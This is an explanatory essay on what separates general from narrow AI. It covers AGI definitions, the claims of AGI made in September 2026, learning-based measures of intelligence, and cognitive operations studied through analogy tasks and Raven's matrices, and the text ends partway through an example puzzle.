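# Which cognitive operations separate general intelligence from narrow AI, and how to test for them

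## General and narrow AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) with the breadth of human competence. Narrow AI is competent only in the domain for which people built or trained it. Definitions of AGI differ widely, but almost all of them start from this distinction. For most of the field's history it was easy to apply, because every working system was plainly narrow. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it much harder to apply. By September 2026, two of the industry's best-known executives had announced that AGI was here, and several researchers who had worked on the idea for decades disagreed.

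A self-driving car is a good example of narrow AI, partly because driving seems to require more than narrow AI. The car has to act quickly and on its own in unpredictable surroundings. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken such a car as a sign of AGI. Google succeeded by using what the essay calls "cheats". Before building its car, the company mapped almost every road, freeway on-ramp and parking lot in the country with high precision. The car cannot fill in a tax return, and its ability to drive does not help it learn how.

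A MIRI essay uses the name "Kludge AI" for a system that joins the best available narrow programs for many separate tasks. It would be superhuman at a few things, mediocre at some and terrible at most, which roughly describes most individual people too. The essay adds that the system's abilities would probably even rise and fall together, as human abilities do, since extra hardware would improve many of them at once. A list of scores might therefore not be enough to distinguish the system from a person. But it would lack the generality needed to take on a more or less arbitrary problem in an unfamiliar setting, and to apply what it learned in one domain to another.

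In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates general intelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. Humans did not evolve with cars or algebra, yet they learn to drive and solve equations within a lifetime. On his account, an AGI can likewise learn domains it knew nothing about when it was switched on. Yudkowsky does not hold that people are perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler problem.

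### Breadth and level of performance

A system's generality, meaning the range of tasks it can attempt, is independent of how well it performs them. The science journalist George Musser illustrates this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else, whereas early large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task described in words. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also treats capability and generality as separate properties that an AGI would need to combine.

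People often confuse breadth of ability with level of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now speak of AGI really mean artificial superintelligence, a system far above the human level. The confusion affects how people interpret evidence. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed a very high level of performance in one domain and no breadth. A record score on a difficult mathematics exam is also evidence of performance in one domain, not of breadth.

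Breadth can mean the range of things a system can already do or the range of things it could learn to do. The two go together in people, as adults can do many things because they were able to learn them. They can be separate in a machine, since engineers might give it many skills without giving it any way to learn new ones.

### Where the term came from

AI research began with the goal of general intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks traces the phrase "artificial intelligence" to a proposal dated August 31, 1955, in which John McCarthy and three colleagues planned a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, including learning. This proved far harder than they expected, and over the following decades most researchers worked on particular problems such as playing chess or recognising speech. By the 1990s, during one of the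 slumps in funding and interest known as AI winters, the original goal had become faintly disreputable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that anyone who even mentioned a machine that really thinks came across as a "nutcase".

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud, used the term in discussing future weapons and the balance of power between states. By the definition that Burnell and colleagues quote, Gubrud meant systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any job in an operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper had little influence on AI researchers, who independently coined the same term a few years later.

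Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates the second coinage to around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001. The editors avoided the existing phrase "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

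Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, used the name for work aimed directly at engineering general intelligence, as opposed to ordinary AI research. In effect, they were calling for a return to the field's original goal. Under their definition, an AGI must handle many kinds of complex problems and also be able to learn to solve problems it had no knowledge of when it was built, a requirement that Gubrud's wording does not emphasize. Goertzel was never wholly happy with the name, pointing out that no real system is totally general and that nobody has an entirely clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

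### How a large language model learns

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the largest models probably have trillions. The input is text that software has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. To write a reply, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

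At the start of training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. The training program takes passages from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that follows. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Suppose a passage runs "She dropped the ice cube into the hot tea, and soon it had", the next word is "melted", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.20. The error is about 1.61. The program calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves all of them slightly. If the probability of "melted" rises to 0.21, the error drops to about 1.56. Training repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

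Training a language model to predict the next word can give it a wide range of abilities because many kinds of knowledge improve prediction. For example, weights that capture in some form the fact that heat melts ice predict a sentence about melting ice better than weights that do not, even though nobody programs this fact into the model. The same is true of grammar, arithmetic, the plots of novels and the syntax of programming languages.

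Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores instead of from example text. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a person, a second model or an automatic checker scores each one. For a programming task, the checker may run the code to test whether it works. The training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Because no one has to supply example answers, the system can find methods that no human wrote down. People still have to choose the problems and decide what earns a high score.

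Both procedures change the weights. Once developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed, but the model can still adapt to material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user might paste in a short grammar of an invented language with twenty sample sentences, and the model may then translate a twenty-first correctly. In-context learning can be quick and flexible, but it is temporary. If the user opens a new conversation without the grammar, the model is no better at the language than it was before. Companies work around this with software that saves notes and places them in later inputs.

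### Broad, but mostly finished learning

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, does not fit the old distinction between general and narrow AI well. OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city scene in a game engine and draft a tax return from a wage statement (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A self-driving car has no comparable range of abilities. If breadth means the range of things a system can already do, it would be unreasonable to call Astra narrow.

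The trouble is with the other meaning of breadth. A new employee who is no better than Astra on the first day will have changed a great deal after six months, while Astra's weights will be the same. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, and asked whether writing things down was only a stopgap. Brockman replied that whether memory ends up in the weights is a detail. He said that what matters is whether the system behaves like "something that can learn, that can learn from you", and that a scratchpad of written notes had gone "unreasonably far" towards that.

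Brockman has a point that it would be arbitrary to define learning as requiring changed weights, since people rely on notebooks too. But his reply leaves open how much of what is learned can be written down. Facts and lists of steps are easy to record, but the feel for a craft that comes from long practice may not be. Later in the same Stratechery interview, Brockman gave a small piece of evidence on this. OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions, called skills, to show their models the right way to do things inside the company, but a number of these made Astra perform worse. Brockman took this as a sign of how well Astra finds its own methods. He may be right, but it also means that written know-how needs revising when the model using it changes.

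### The claims of September 2026

Fried reports that at the press briefing for Astra, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to judge whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares this with the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman does not seem to have claimed that Astra meets that standard. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman told Stratechery that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold", a prediction about people's opinions that could come true even if they don't agree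 on what the threshold is.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on the social network X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang had already said on a podcast in March that AGI was here (Fortune, 2026), so Astra is very unlikely to have been the first system to meet his standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Fortune, September 2026). The question is reasonable because Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips, but such an incentive would not make Huang wrong. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, reports Marcus's more substantial complaint that Huang had given "no evidence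 and no definitions". It also faults Marcus for helping to develop one definition of AGI and then arguing from a different and harder list of requirements.

Marcus was correct that the definitions were missing. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined both executives' statements and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The society, a research organisation with its own conference and journal on AGI, added that no generally accepted test exists. Many have been proposed, including making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree, doing the jobs for which people are paid, and completing at least eight of the ten very different tasks on the list that Marcus was using. The AGI Society also raised the question of which system should be credited with a result. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed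 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. A result that several systems produce together does not show that any one of them is general.

Agüera y Arcas thinks the announcements of AGI came years late. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, repeating a case he and Peter Norvig had made in a 2023 essay. A language model trains on one task, as a chess engine does, but predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that does it gains an open-ended range of abilities. People who lose their language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, which suggests that language and reasoning are separate in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language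 models have no such clean separation. If he is right, the argument that training on one task yields a narrow system fails, but the system may still be unable to learn whatever it meets next.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees with him roughly on this point. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Goertzel has different doubts. Having used Astra, he finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first objection is weak by his own distinction between generality and degree of intelligence, because a machine that could do everything he can do would be very general. The missing spark is a more serious objection, but he offers it as an impression from use, and he would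 have to describe it much more exactly before anyone could test it.

None of these three disputes that Astra can do many things. They disagree about how it came to do them and what it could do next. Settling this requires asking which internal operations a system must be able to perform to count as general, rather than listing more of Astra's accomplishments.

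## General intelligence defined as independent learning

Many researchers think independent learning is what makes a system generally intelligent. A system learns independently if it acquires new knowledge or skills without a person designing it for that purpose or supervising each step. On this view, Astra's existing abilities would matter less than whether it could master something nobody had prepared it for.

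The idea that general intelligence is the ability to learn independently is about as old as AI research. Its best-known modern defense is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, who contrasts two early definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky wanted machines that do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, as later paraphrased, wanted machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Deep Blue meets Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's, because IBM built it specifically to play chess.

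Like McCarthy, Goertzel and Pennachin require an AGI to learn to solve problems it did not know about at its creation. They also ask for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the opening chapter of their book adds that learning should be incremental, with each skill helping the system acquire harder ones. Their wording still allows problems that are new to the system but that its developers anticipated, such as this year's bar exam for a chatbot trained on thousands of older questions. Chollet therefore wants tasks that the developers did not know about either.

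### Why skill is not enough

The argument for defining general intelligence by learning starts from the ways in which developers can produce skill. In Chollet's version, it runs roughly as follows:

- Developers can make a system highly skilled at a task by programming the solution into it.
- They can also do it by training the system on enough examples to cover nearly every situation that the task presents.
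- A system that got its skill in either way may be helpless at anything else.
- So skill at a task, however great, does not show that a system is general.
- If a system becomes skilled at many tasks that its developers did not anticipate, with little relevant knowledge at the start and little practice, neither method can explain its success.
- So acquiring skill under those conditions does show generality, at least over the range of tasks that someone has tried.

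To illustrate programming, Chollet imagines an engineer who studies one type of IQ test question and writes a program that solves it. The engineer's thinking was intelligent, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. To illustrate training, he describes a program that stores every situation it has seen with the right response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that response. With unlimited examples, this program could play any video game well, but it would never get better at generalising, because how far it can apply an example to new situations depends only on how it measures similarity.

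Skill is better evidence of general intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that would also have helped them learn many other things.

I think the weakest step in Chollet's argument is from skill at one task to skill in general. Developers can produce skill at chess with enough programming or training data, but they could hardly program ten thousand unrelated tasks or cover every case in training, so very wide skill is some evidence of an ability to generalise. Chollet also compared the deep learning systems of 2019 to the program that looks up its nearest example, though he allowed that later methods might do better. That comparison now looks too harsh, because a language model that reads a short grammar of an invented language and then translates a new sentence has no stored translation to copy.

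### Success in unfamiliar environments

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already tried to express the idea mathematically. Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) condensed the many definitions they had collected into one: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and each correct guess earns a reward. The agent should always guess one if the coins are fair, but none or two may be a better guess if they are heavily biased.

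Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out no more than 1 unit of reward in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
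- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
- Σ means that the products for all the environments are added together.

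An agent must learn to score well, even though the formula has no term for learning. The agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, and E contains coin games with many different biases. Always guessing one head will do badly in many of these games, but an agent can do well in most of them by keeping count of the results and adjusting its guesses. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents that try simple explanations first, as people do when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10.

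Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It earns a great deal of reward in the chess environment, but that environment has little weight because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue earns almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below an extremely simple learner that keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation. This learner takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. The ranking is right for a measure of generality, though it will seem perverse to anyone who uses "intelligent" to mean good at difficult things.

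Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. The choice of reference computer can also change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter accept both points and present the formula as a definition from which others might build approximate tests. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that no system with finite resources could perform strongly across all computable environments. That would be a serious fault in a target for engineers but a smaller one in a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

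### Counting what the learner was given

Legg and Hutter's formula takes no account of how much an agent knew at the start. Fast learning does raise the score, because an agent that is slow to work out its environment misses rewards, but so does knowledge that the designers put in. Chollet corrects for this by dividing a system's skill by what went into it. In simplified form, each task contributes:

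(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the share of a solution that the system already has before training. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured against the length of the same solution. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again if the learner receives it again, so experience can exceed 1. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution still missing from the combination of the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles all the training examples. If that program is good enough for the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score.

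Suppose that systems A and B learn an unfamiliar card game until each reaches a skill of 0.8. Both start with priors of 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. A needs experience of 0.3 and B needs 1.5. A therefore scores (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1, and B scores (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 1.5) = 0.25. By this measure, A is four times as intelligent as B, even though they would win the same number of games.

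The developers of a third system, C, wrote most of a winning strategy into it. Its priors are 0.7, and it reaches the same skill with experience of only 0.1. Because C starts with most of the solution, it has less to generalise, so the difficulty drops to, say, 0.2. C's score is 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2, the lowest of the three, even though it practised least.

The full definition also weights tasks by their value and averages over a chosen range of them, which Chollet calls the scope. Its quantities again depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so a tester has to use stand-ins, such as the number of examples a system sees. Chollet's own attempt at a test was ARC, a set of puzzles that draw only on basic assumptions about objects, space, number and agents. He does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. I mostly agree with *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written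 as a dialogue, which doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it.

Chollet's ratio counts information but ignores the time and computing power a system uses. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, includes limits on both in his definition. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, so it has to manage its own memory and processing. It must work in real time, with new tasks arriving at any moment and solutions losing value the longer they take. It must also be open to tasks and information of any content, including information that contradicts what it already believes. Wang holds that an ordinary sorting program, however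 useful, has no intelligence, because it follows a predetermined procedure that it has the resources to complete.

Legg and Hutter reject the requirement that a definition of intelligence mention limited resources as either superfluous or wrong. If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The highest scorer on their scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and that nobody could build. I think they are right about the word "intelligent", but limited resources affect what a real learner has to do. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, points out that a system with finite memory must sometimes forget, and do so sensibly, a problem AIXI does not have.

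Wang's definition has a different weakness, because a system could meet it by adapting constantly and still be bad at everything it tried. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggest giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how people use the word "intelligence" when they talk about animals and human experts.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, keep the emphasis on learning. Their Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a system capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They drop the word "general" because they think people are specialists who feel general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player compared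 with other people but a poor one compared with computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough, so people can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. The reply is sound, but that fraction includes plumbing, medicine and algebra, a far wider range than a self-driving car can handle.

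Measuring speed alone brings back the problem that Chollet's ratio addresses. System C would probably adapt fastest of the three because its developers had done most of the work. Goldfeder and colleagues also hope that measuring adaptation will spare researchers an endless list of benchmarks. Their approach may shorten the list, but researchers would still have to choose which new tasks to time, and the proposal does not define what makes a task useful.

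### Four hard cases

A definition of general intelligence as independent learning must also require breadth, or it will include narrow systems that AGI is supposed to exclude. For example, a program given the rules of one board game could become the best player in the world by playing millions of games against itself. It would learn independently, since no person shows it good moves or supervises its practice, but it would still be narrow. Goertzel and Pennachin include breadth by specifying a variety of problems, and Legg and Hutter include it by summing over environments. Chollet also distinguishes the finished player, which has the skill, from the training procedure that produced it. If the same procedure can also master other games, it is somewhat general even though each player it produces is not.

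A language model with broad abilities and fixed weights is harder to judge. Xu takes it as an axiom that a system that cannot learn is not intelligent, and concludes that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training and none afterwards. On that reading, Astra stopped being intelligent when OpenAI finished training it. But this assumes that learning requires a change in the weights, a condition absent from Legg and Hutter's mathematics. Their agent π is a fixed function that maps the entire history of observations, rewards and actions to the next action. The agent learns in the sense that a longer history leads it to act differently, which is also how in-context learning works.

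Such a model differs from Legg and Hutter's agent because it usually loses its history when a conversation ends. Critics who object to calling the model general should therefore say that it does not keep what it learns, which is more precise than saying that it does not learn.

A person with profound amnesia may be in a similar position if she can hold a conversation and solve a kind of logic puzzle she has never seen, but remembers nothing of it the next day. She fails the requirement that learning be incremental. Under Xu's axiom, she is intelligent only if working out a new puzzle counts as learning, and most people would rather stretch the meaning of "learning" than call her unintelligent. Under Chollet's formal definition, she gets full credit on short tasks, partly because he simplifies the mathematics by resetting each system to a blank state before every new task, so forgetting between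 tasks doesn't lower its score. He notes that the definition could be extended to lifelong learning, and she would presumably do much worse under that version.

If we call this woman generally intelligent, we can't consistently rule out a language model only because it forgets. There may be other reasons to treat them differently. She acquired her abilities from far less text, and she may reason more reliably. But these are claims about efficiency and reasoning, and they need separate evidence.

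The last case is a learner that can eventually master almost anything, but only by trying every possibility. Suppose it faces a row of locks with four-digit codes. On each lock, it tries every code from 0000 upwards until one works, then records that code. If the first four codes are 4013, 4020, 4027 and 4034, a person will probably try 4041 on the fifth lock. The exhaustive learner will need over 4,000 attempts to reach that code. It learns independently and its scope is enormous, so an unqualified learning definition would count it as highly general. The qualified definitions give a more sensible result. It scores worse on Chollet's ratio because it needs so much experience, and it fails Wang's real-time condition wherever the answer is needed soon.

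Trial and error is a sign of low intelligence only when the codes have a pattern that the learner could have used. If the codes were random, no learner could do better. It also matters whether the trials happen in the world or inside the system. A program that considered 10,000 rules internally and then opened the fifth lock at the first attempt would do very well on Chollet's ratio, which ignores computation. He acknowledges that efficiency in computing, time, energy or risk might matter for other purposes.

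### What a learning score leaves unexplained

Defining general intelligence as independent learning settles some practical questions about testing. A result is stronger evidence when the developers could not have prepared the system for the task, and whoever reports it should say what the system already knew and how much practice it had. Mastering one game is not enough to show general intelligence, and neither is showing that the system's weights have changed.

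Υ is much less helpful for diagnosing why a system fails, because Legg and Hutter deliberately place no conditions on what happens inside an agent. Two of their own examples show the problem. In one environment, the agent can press "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The simple learner with the table cannot master this, because it does not connect its present action with its previous one. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and earn much more on the way down. A learner that considers only the next reward will nearly always rest. Both failures lower Υ, but the first calls for a longer memory and the second for looking further ahead, and Legg and Hutter can tell them apart only because they designed the agents.

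The later definitions leave much the same gap. Xu includes "certain principles" in his definition of AGI but deliberately leaves them unspecified, because researchers disagree about whether they should include reasoning, planning, perception or something else. Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten faculties, which also include attention, memory and reasoning, and want tasks that isolate each faculty so that testers can diagnose a system's weaknesses. The faculties depend on one another, so a low score for learning could come from a weakness in any of several.

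In the row of locks example, a learner that fails at the fifth lock may have forgotten the earlier codes, or it may have remembered them but never compared them. Both learners get the same score. If the tester leaves the four codes on display, the forgetful learner may succeed, but the other will still fail until someone asks it how each code differs from the one before. To design these two variations, the tester needs an idea of the steps that lead from four codes to a fifth, and defining general intelligence as learning does not supply one.

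## What a cognitive operation is and how to specify one

The person who tries 4041 on the fifth lock has compared each code with the one before it and found that the codes rise by seven. This comparison is a cognitive operation, a transformation of information that someone can specify and that can serve many tasks. Its input is a pair of codes, and its output is the difference between them. Its condition of use is that both codes are available, either on display or in memory. Its characteristic failure is that a system without it may recite all four codes perfectly but be unable to work out the fifth.

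An operation differs from a task, an ability, and a physical mechanism. A task is a problem given to a system. Opening the fifth lock is a task, and the exhaustive learner completes it without comparing any codes. An ability is a level of performance across a family of related tasks, whatever operations produce it. Someone who does well on number series and lock codes has a high ability in that family, even if she solves them by remembering hundreds of old puzzles. A physical mechanism is the matter that carries out the operation, such as neurons or a computer chip.

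In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave a standard way of separating these descriptions, using the example of a cash register. At the computational level, the machine adds prices. Addition is the right operation partly because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. At the algorithmic level, the machine represents prices as decimal digits and adds them from the right, carrying where necessary. At the implementation level, the digits may be positions of metal wheels or voltages in a circuit.

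An operation's input and output belong to Marr's computational level, but its characteristic failure usually comes from the algorithmic level. A child who has memorised sums up to 20 and a child who adds digit by digit will both say that 7 + 5 is 12. If they are asked for 27 + 15, the first has no answer, and the second will say 32 if she forgets to carry. A specification can leave the implementation open, because requiring the same implementation as a person's would exclude every machine, however similar its reasoning.

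Marr's levels don't determine how finely to divide a task into operations. Adding, for example, is one operation to a shopkeeper but many to a chip designer. A reasonable rule for testing is to keep dividing as long as the parts can fail separately and in different ways.

### Relations, goals and components

The British psychologist Charles Spearman tried to name the basic operations of thought in *The Nature of "Intelligence"* (1923). In the eduction (drawing out) of relations, thinking of two items "tends to evoke immediately a knowing of relation between them". A listener does this on hearing two notes and recognising the interval as a fifth. In the eduction of correlates, a person starts from one item and a relation and arrives at the other item, like a singer who hears a note and sings the fifth above it. Spearman thought this second operation could produce ideas a person had never met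 in experience. People in his trials who were shown two shades of a colour could imagine the shade between them.

Answering an analogy question requires both operations. Spearman asked adults to complete "warmth is to stove as sharpness is to" with *fireplace*, *tool*, *heat* or *cut*. The answer is *tool*, because sharpness is a property of a tool, just as warmth is a property of a stove. Weaker candidates sometimes chose *cut*, which is related to sharpness in a different way.

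Spearman also saw that a person can answer correctly without using the relation. Someone who gives *bad* as the opposite of *good* may only have heard the words together many times. A mistake can be better evidence that the person used the relation. One university student gave *careful* as the opposite of *clumsy*, which is unlikely to have come from habit.

Spearman specified each operation's inputs and outputs, but gave no procedure for finding the relation that a question needs. The word "immediately" in his account doesn't fill this gap, because any two items are related in many ways. A stove, for example, both has warmth and produces it.

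Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon (1958) wrote their procedures as computer programs. They held that explaining a piece of behaviour meant supplying a program of basic information processes that generates it. They pointed out that such a program yields very exact predictions, including which of a series of mathematical problems it will solve and how much difficulty each will cause.

Their General Problem Solver, or GPS, used an operation called means-ends analysis. The program compares its current state with the goal, picks a difference between them and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action cannot run yet, making it possible becomes a subgoal. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary, gives a trace of GPS working on a logic problem. Near the end, the program has "(P or Q) and R" and needs "(Q or P) and R". It finds a difference in the left-hand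 part, applies a rule that swaps P and Q, compares again and finds that the expressions match. Earlier in the trace, GPS rejects a subgoal because it is no easier than a goal already on the list, which helps to prevent the program from looping.

This is a much fuller specification than Spearman's. Means-ends analysis takes a current state and a goal as input and outputs an action or a subgoal. It works only if the system can describe how the two differ and identify actions that reduce those differences. It typically gets stuck when reaching the goal requires first moving away from it, as in a sliding-tile puzzle where the player must disturb tiles already in place.

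GPS could apply a general method, means-ends analysis, to logic and to quite different puzzles, but it could not learn a new domain on its own. People had to describe the objects, actions and relevant differences in each one. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, regarded means-ends analysis as a good general description of human thinking, but held that it needed some measure of the strength of what a person has learned. Without one, it could not explain why the same person's performance varies or why practice improves it.

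In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Sternberg tried to measure operations in people. His 1977 study of analogies explicitly acknowledged Spearman's influence (Lovie and Lovie, 2011, *The psychologist as philosopher*). OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, lists Sternberg's five components as encoding, inference, mapping, application and response. To solve "white is to black as yes is to what?", a person first encodes the meanings of the words, then infers that white and black are opposites. The person next maps white to yes, since both begin a pair, applies the relation to yes to get no, and responds by saying or marking it. Inference is close to Spearman's eduction of relations, and application to his eduction of correlates.

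Sternberg (1987), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, distinguished this theory from his method, componential analysis, which breaks overall performance on a task into such components. The method often uses response times. In a simple version:

total time = Σ (number of times a component runs × time for each run) + a constant

Suppose two picture analogies are identical except that the figures in the first pair differ in one feature in one analogy and in two features in the other. If people take 0.3 seconds longer on the analogy with two differences, inferring the extra difference takes an estimated 0.3 seconds. This estimate assumes that the components run one after another and that adding a step to one does not change the others.

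Componential analysis also requires checking whether people who perform a component well do well on other reasoning tests, as they should if the component matters generally. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) reports that one study found a correlation between the speed of simple inferences and reasoning ability, but that several others found no significant correlation between the speed of particular inference processes and performance on more complex reasoning. Perhaps strong reasoners differ from weaker ones more in how they organise many steps than in how fast they carry out each step.

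### Two programs that took an intelligence test

Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell investigated this possibility with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test designed by a student of Spearman's. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with the last cell empty, and the person chooses the missing figure from eight options. Twelve students solved 34 of the problems while thinking aloud, and a camera tracked their eyes. All of them worked in small steps, looking back and forth between pairs of cells and usually finding one rule at a time, with long gaps between rules.

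Carpenter and colleagues then built two programs out of if-then rules. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student. BETTERAVEN solved 32, about as many as the best student. Two main improvements account for the difference:

- **More abstract rule induction.** BETTERAVEN can match a figure in one cell with the absence of a figure in another. This allows it to find the rule that a figure appears in exactly two of the three cells in a row, which FAIRAVEN cannot do.
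- **Better goal management.** BETTERAVEN has a goal monitor of 15 if-then rules. It makes the program look for one rule at a time, records what the program has already explained, and returns to an earlier point when an idea fails.

They tested this explanation by impairing BETTERAVEN. Without the rule about two of the three cells, it solved nine fewer problems, which brought it down to FAIRAVEN's level. In other versions, rules and goals had to share limited memory. Compared with the intact program, a version that could hold only three rules before it began to lose goals from memory solved 11 fewer problems. A version with room for four rules solved eight fewer, and one with room for five solved four fewer.

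These experiments show what the program needed, which may not be what people need. A separate study of 45 students gives some evidence about people. The students took Raven's test and also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Carpenter and colleagues taught them a strategy beforehand, so they had little to discover but many subgoals to remember. Errors on the two tests correlated at 0.77. This alone could mean only that some students were better at everything, but weaker scorers on Raven's test made more mistakes than strong scorers mainly on moves that required new subgoals. On the other moves, both groups made similarly few mistakes.

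People converted the pictures into written descriptions for both programs, and the programs started with a list of possible rules, so they had to recognise a rule rather than invent one. FAIRAVEN's results also depended more sharply on difficulty than an average student's do. It made no errors on the easier problems and failed 90% of the harder ones, while students near the median failed 17% and 70%. Even so, the two programs show exactly what an average solver might be missing, which a test score cannot do.

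### A small matrix, step by step

The following puzzle has the same form as Raven's problems. Each cell contains a black figure and a white figure.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| black circle, white circle | black circle, white square | black circle, white triangle |
| black square, white square | black square, white triangle | black square, white circle |
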